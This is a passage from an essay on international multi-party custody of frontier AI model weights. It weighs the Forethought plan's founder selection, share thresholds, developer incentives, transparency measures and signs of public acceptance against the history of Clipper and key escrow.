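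Under the Forethought plan, the public would have no direct say in choosing the custodians. MacAskill picked the nine founders for their intelligence ties or their role in chipmaking, but left out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's cutting-edge chips, to improve the chances that China would join. It is reasonable to expect founders chosen this way to be able to make a deal, but the selection gives everyone else little reason to trust them.

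MacAskill admits that the founding group would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and Forethought defends it only on the grounds that it may be the one feasible alternative to control by a single country. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people. The 10% of equity set aside for countries in good standing is roughly 0.05% each if around 180 other countries share it. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment. These countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would hold no part of the key and so could not use it to enforce that promise.

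Founders could improve this without giving up much power by reserving some shares for custodians from countries outside the group, chosen by those countries. With 12 shares and a threshold of eight, any eight of the nine founders could still act without the outside custodians. The three outside custodians could see every request and vote to refuse it, but they could not block it by themselves. This arrangement might make the US less willing to join.

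Developers would need a reason to stay in a custody arrangement. The Forethought plan offers them contracts, a chance to buy equity, and training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise have, which are stronger incentives than a six-month export license. But the history of the Key Recovery Alliance suggests that companies will support custody only as long as the reward lasts. If the reward is relief from a restriction the government itself imposed, the government should expect companies to lobby against the restriction instead.

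Concern about foreign sales worked against key escrow, but it might favor multi-party custody. Overseas customers disliked escrow because it gave the US government access to their messages. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, overseas customers learned that the US government could also take away a model they relied on. A British or Japanese company might therefore prefer a model that its own government helps to control. A Brazilian company would not have that reassurance and could turn to an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier.

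The root-zone ceremonies suggest how much a custody body could safely make public. It could publish its members, thresholds, procedures and audits, and a record of when custodians unlocked a model, who voted for it, and for what general purpose. It would have to keep the shares, the weights and some details of physical security secret. National security agencies might also ask to hide particular uses, but the body could still announce each unlocking immediately and publish the reason after a fixed delay. If outsiders cannot learn even the number of unlockings, they have little more information than the people who commented on Clipper in 1993.

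Trust can also fade after a good start. In 1979 the NSA, which had alarmed academics by trying to restrict their work on cryptography, began discussing the problem openly with them. These talks produced a consensus on when the agency could review research and the limits of those reviews. According to Vermeer, most of that consensus had disappeared by the 1990s, partly because the two sides did not keep talking and companies felt excluded from decisions.

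### How to recognize acceptance

Signatures on a contract are poor evidence of acceptance. The government bought thousands of Clipper telephones and left most of them in boxes. The behavior of people who are free to leave would be more informative. Developers would show that they valued a custody arrangement by staying in it after their subsidies ended, and customers would show it by choosing the arrangement's models over comparable ones without custodians. Countries without a share would show it by keeping to the training limits when they were able to break them.

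A disputed vote would be an even better test. If the US wanted to unlock a model, four custodians refused, and the US accepted the result and stayed in the project, other members would have good reason to believe that the rules restrained the strongest country. Until something like that happened, they would know only that the custodians could agree when nothing important divided them.

Opinion polls could help if pollsters asked the same question in member and non-member countries, explained the arrangement in neutral terms, and repeated the survey after the first serious mistake. Support that lasted after a published failure would mean much more than support from people who had never heard of one.
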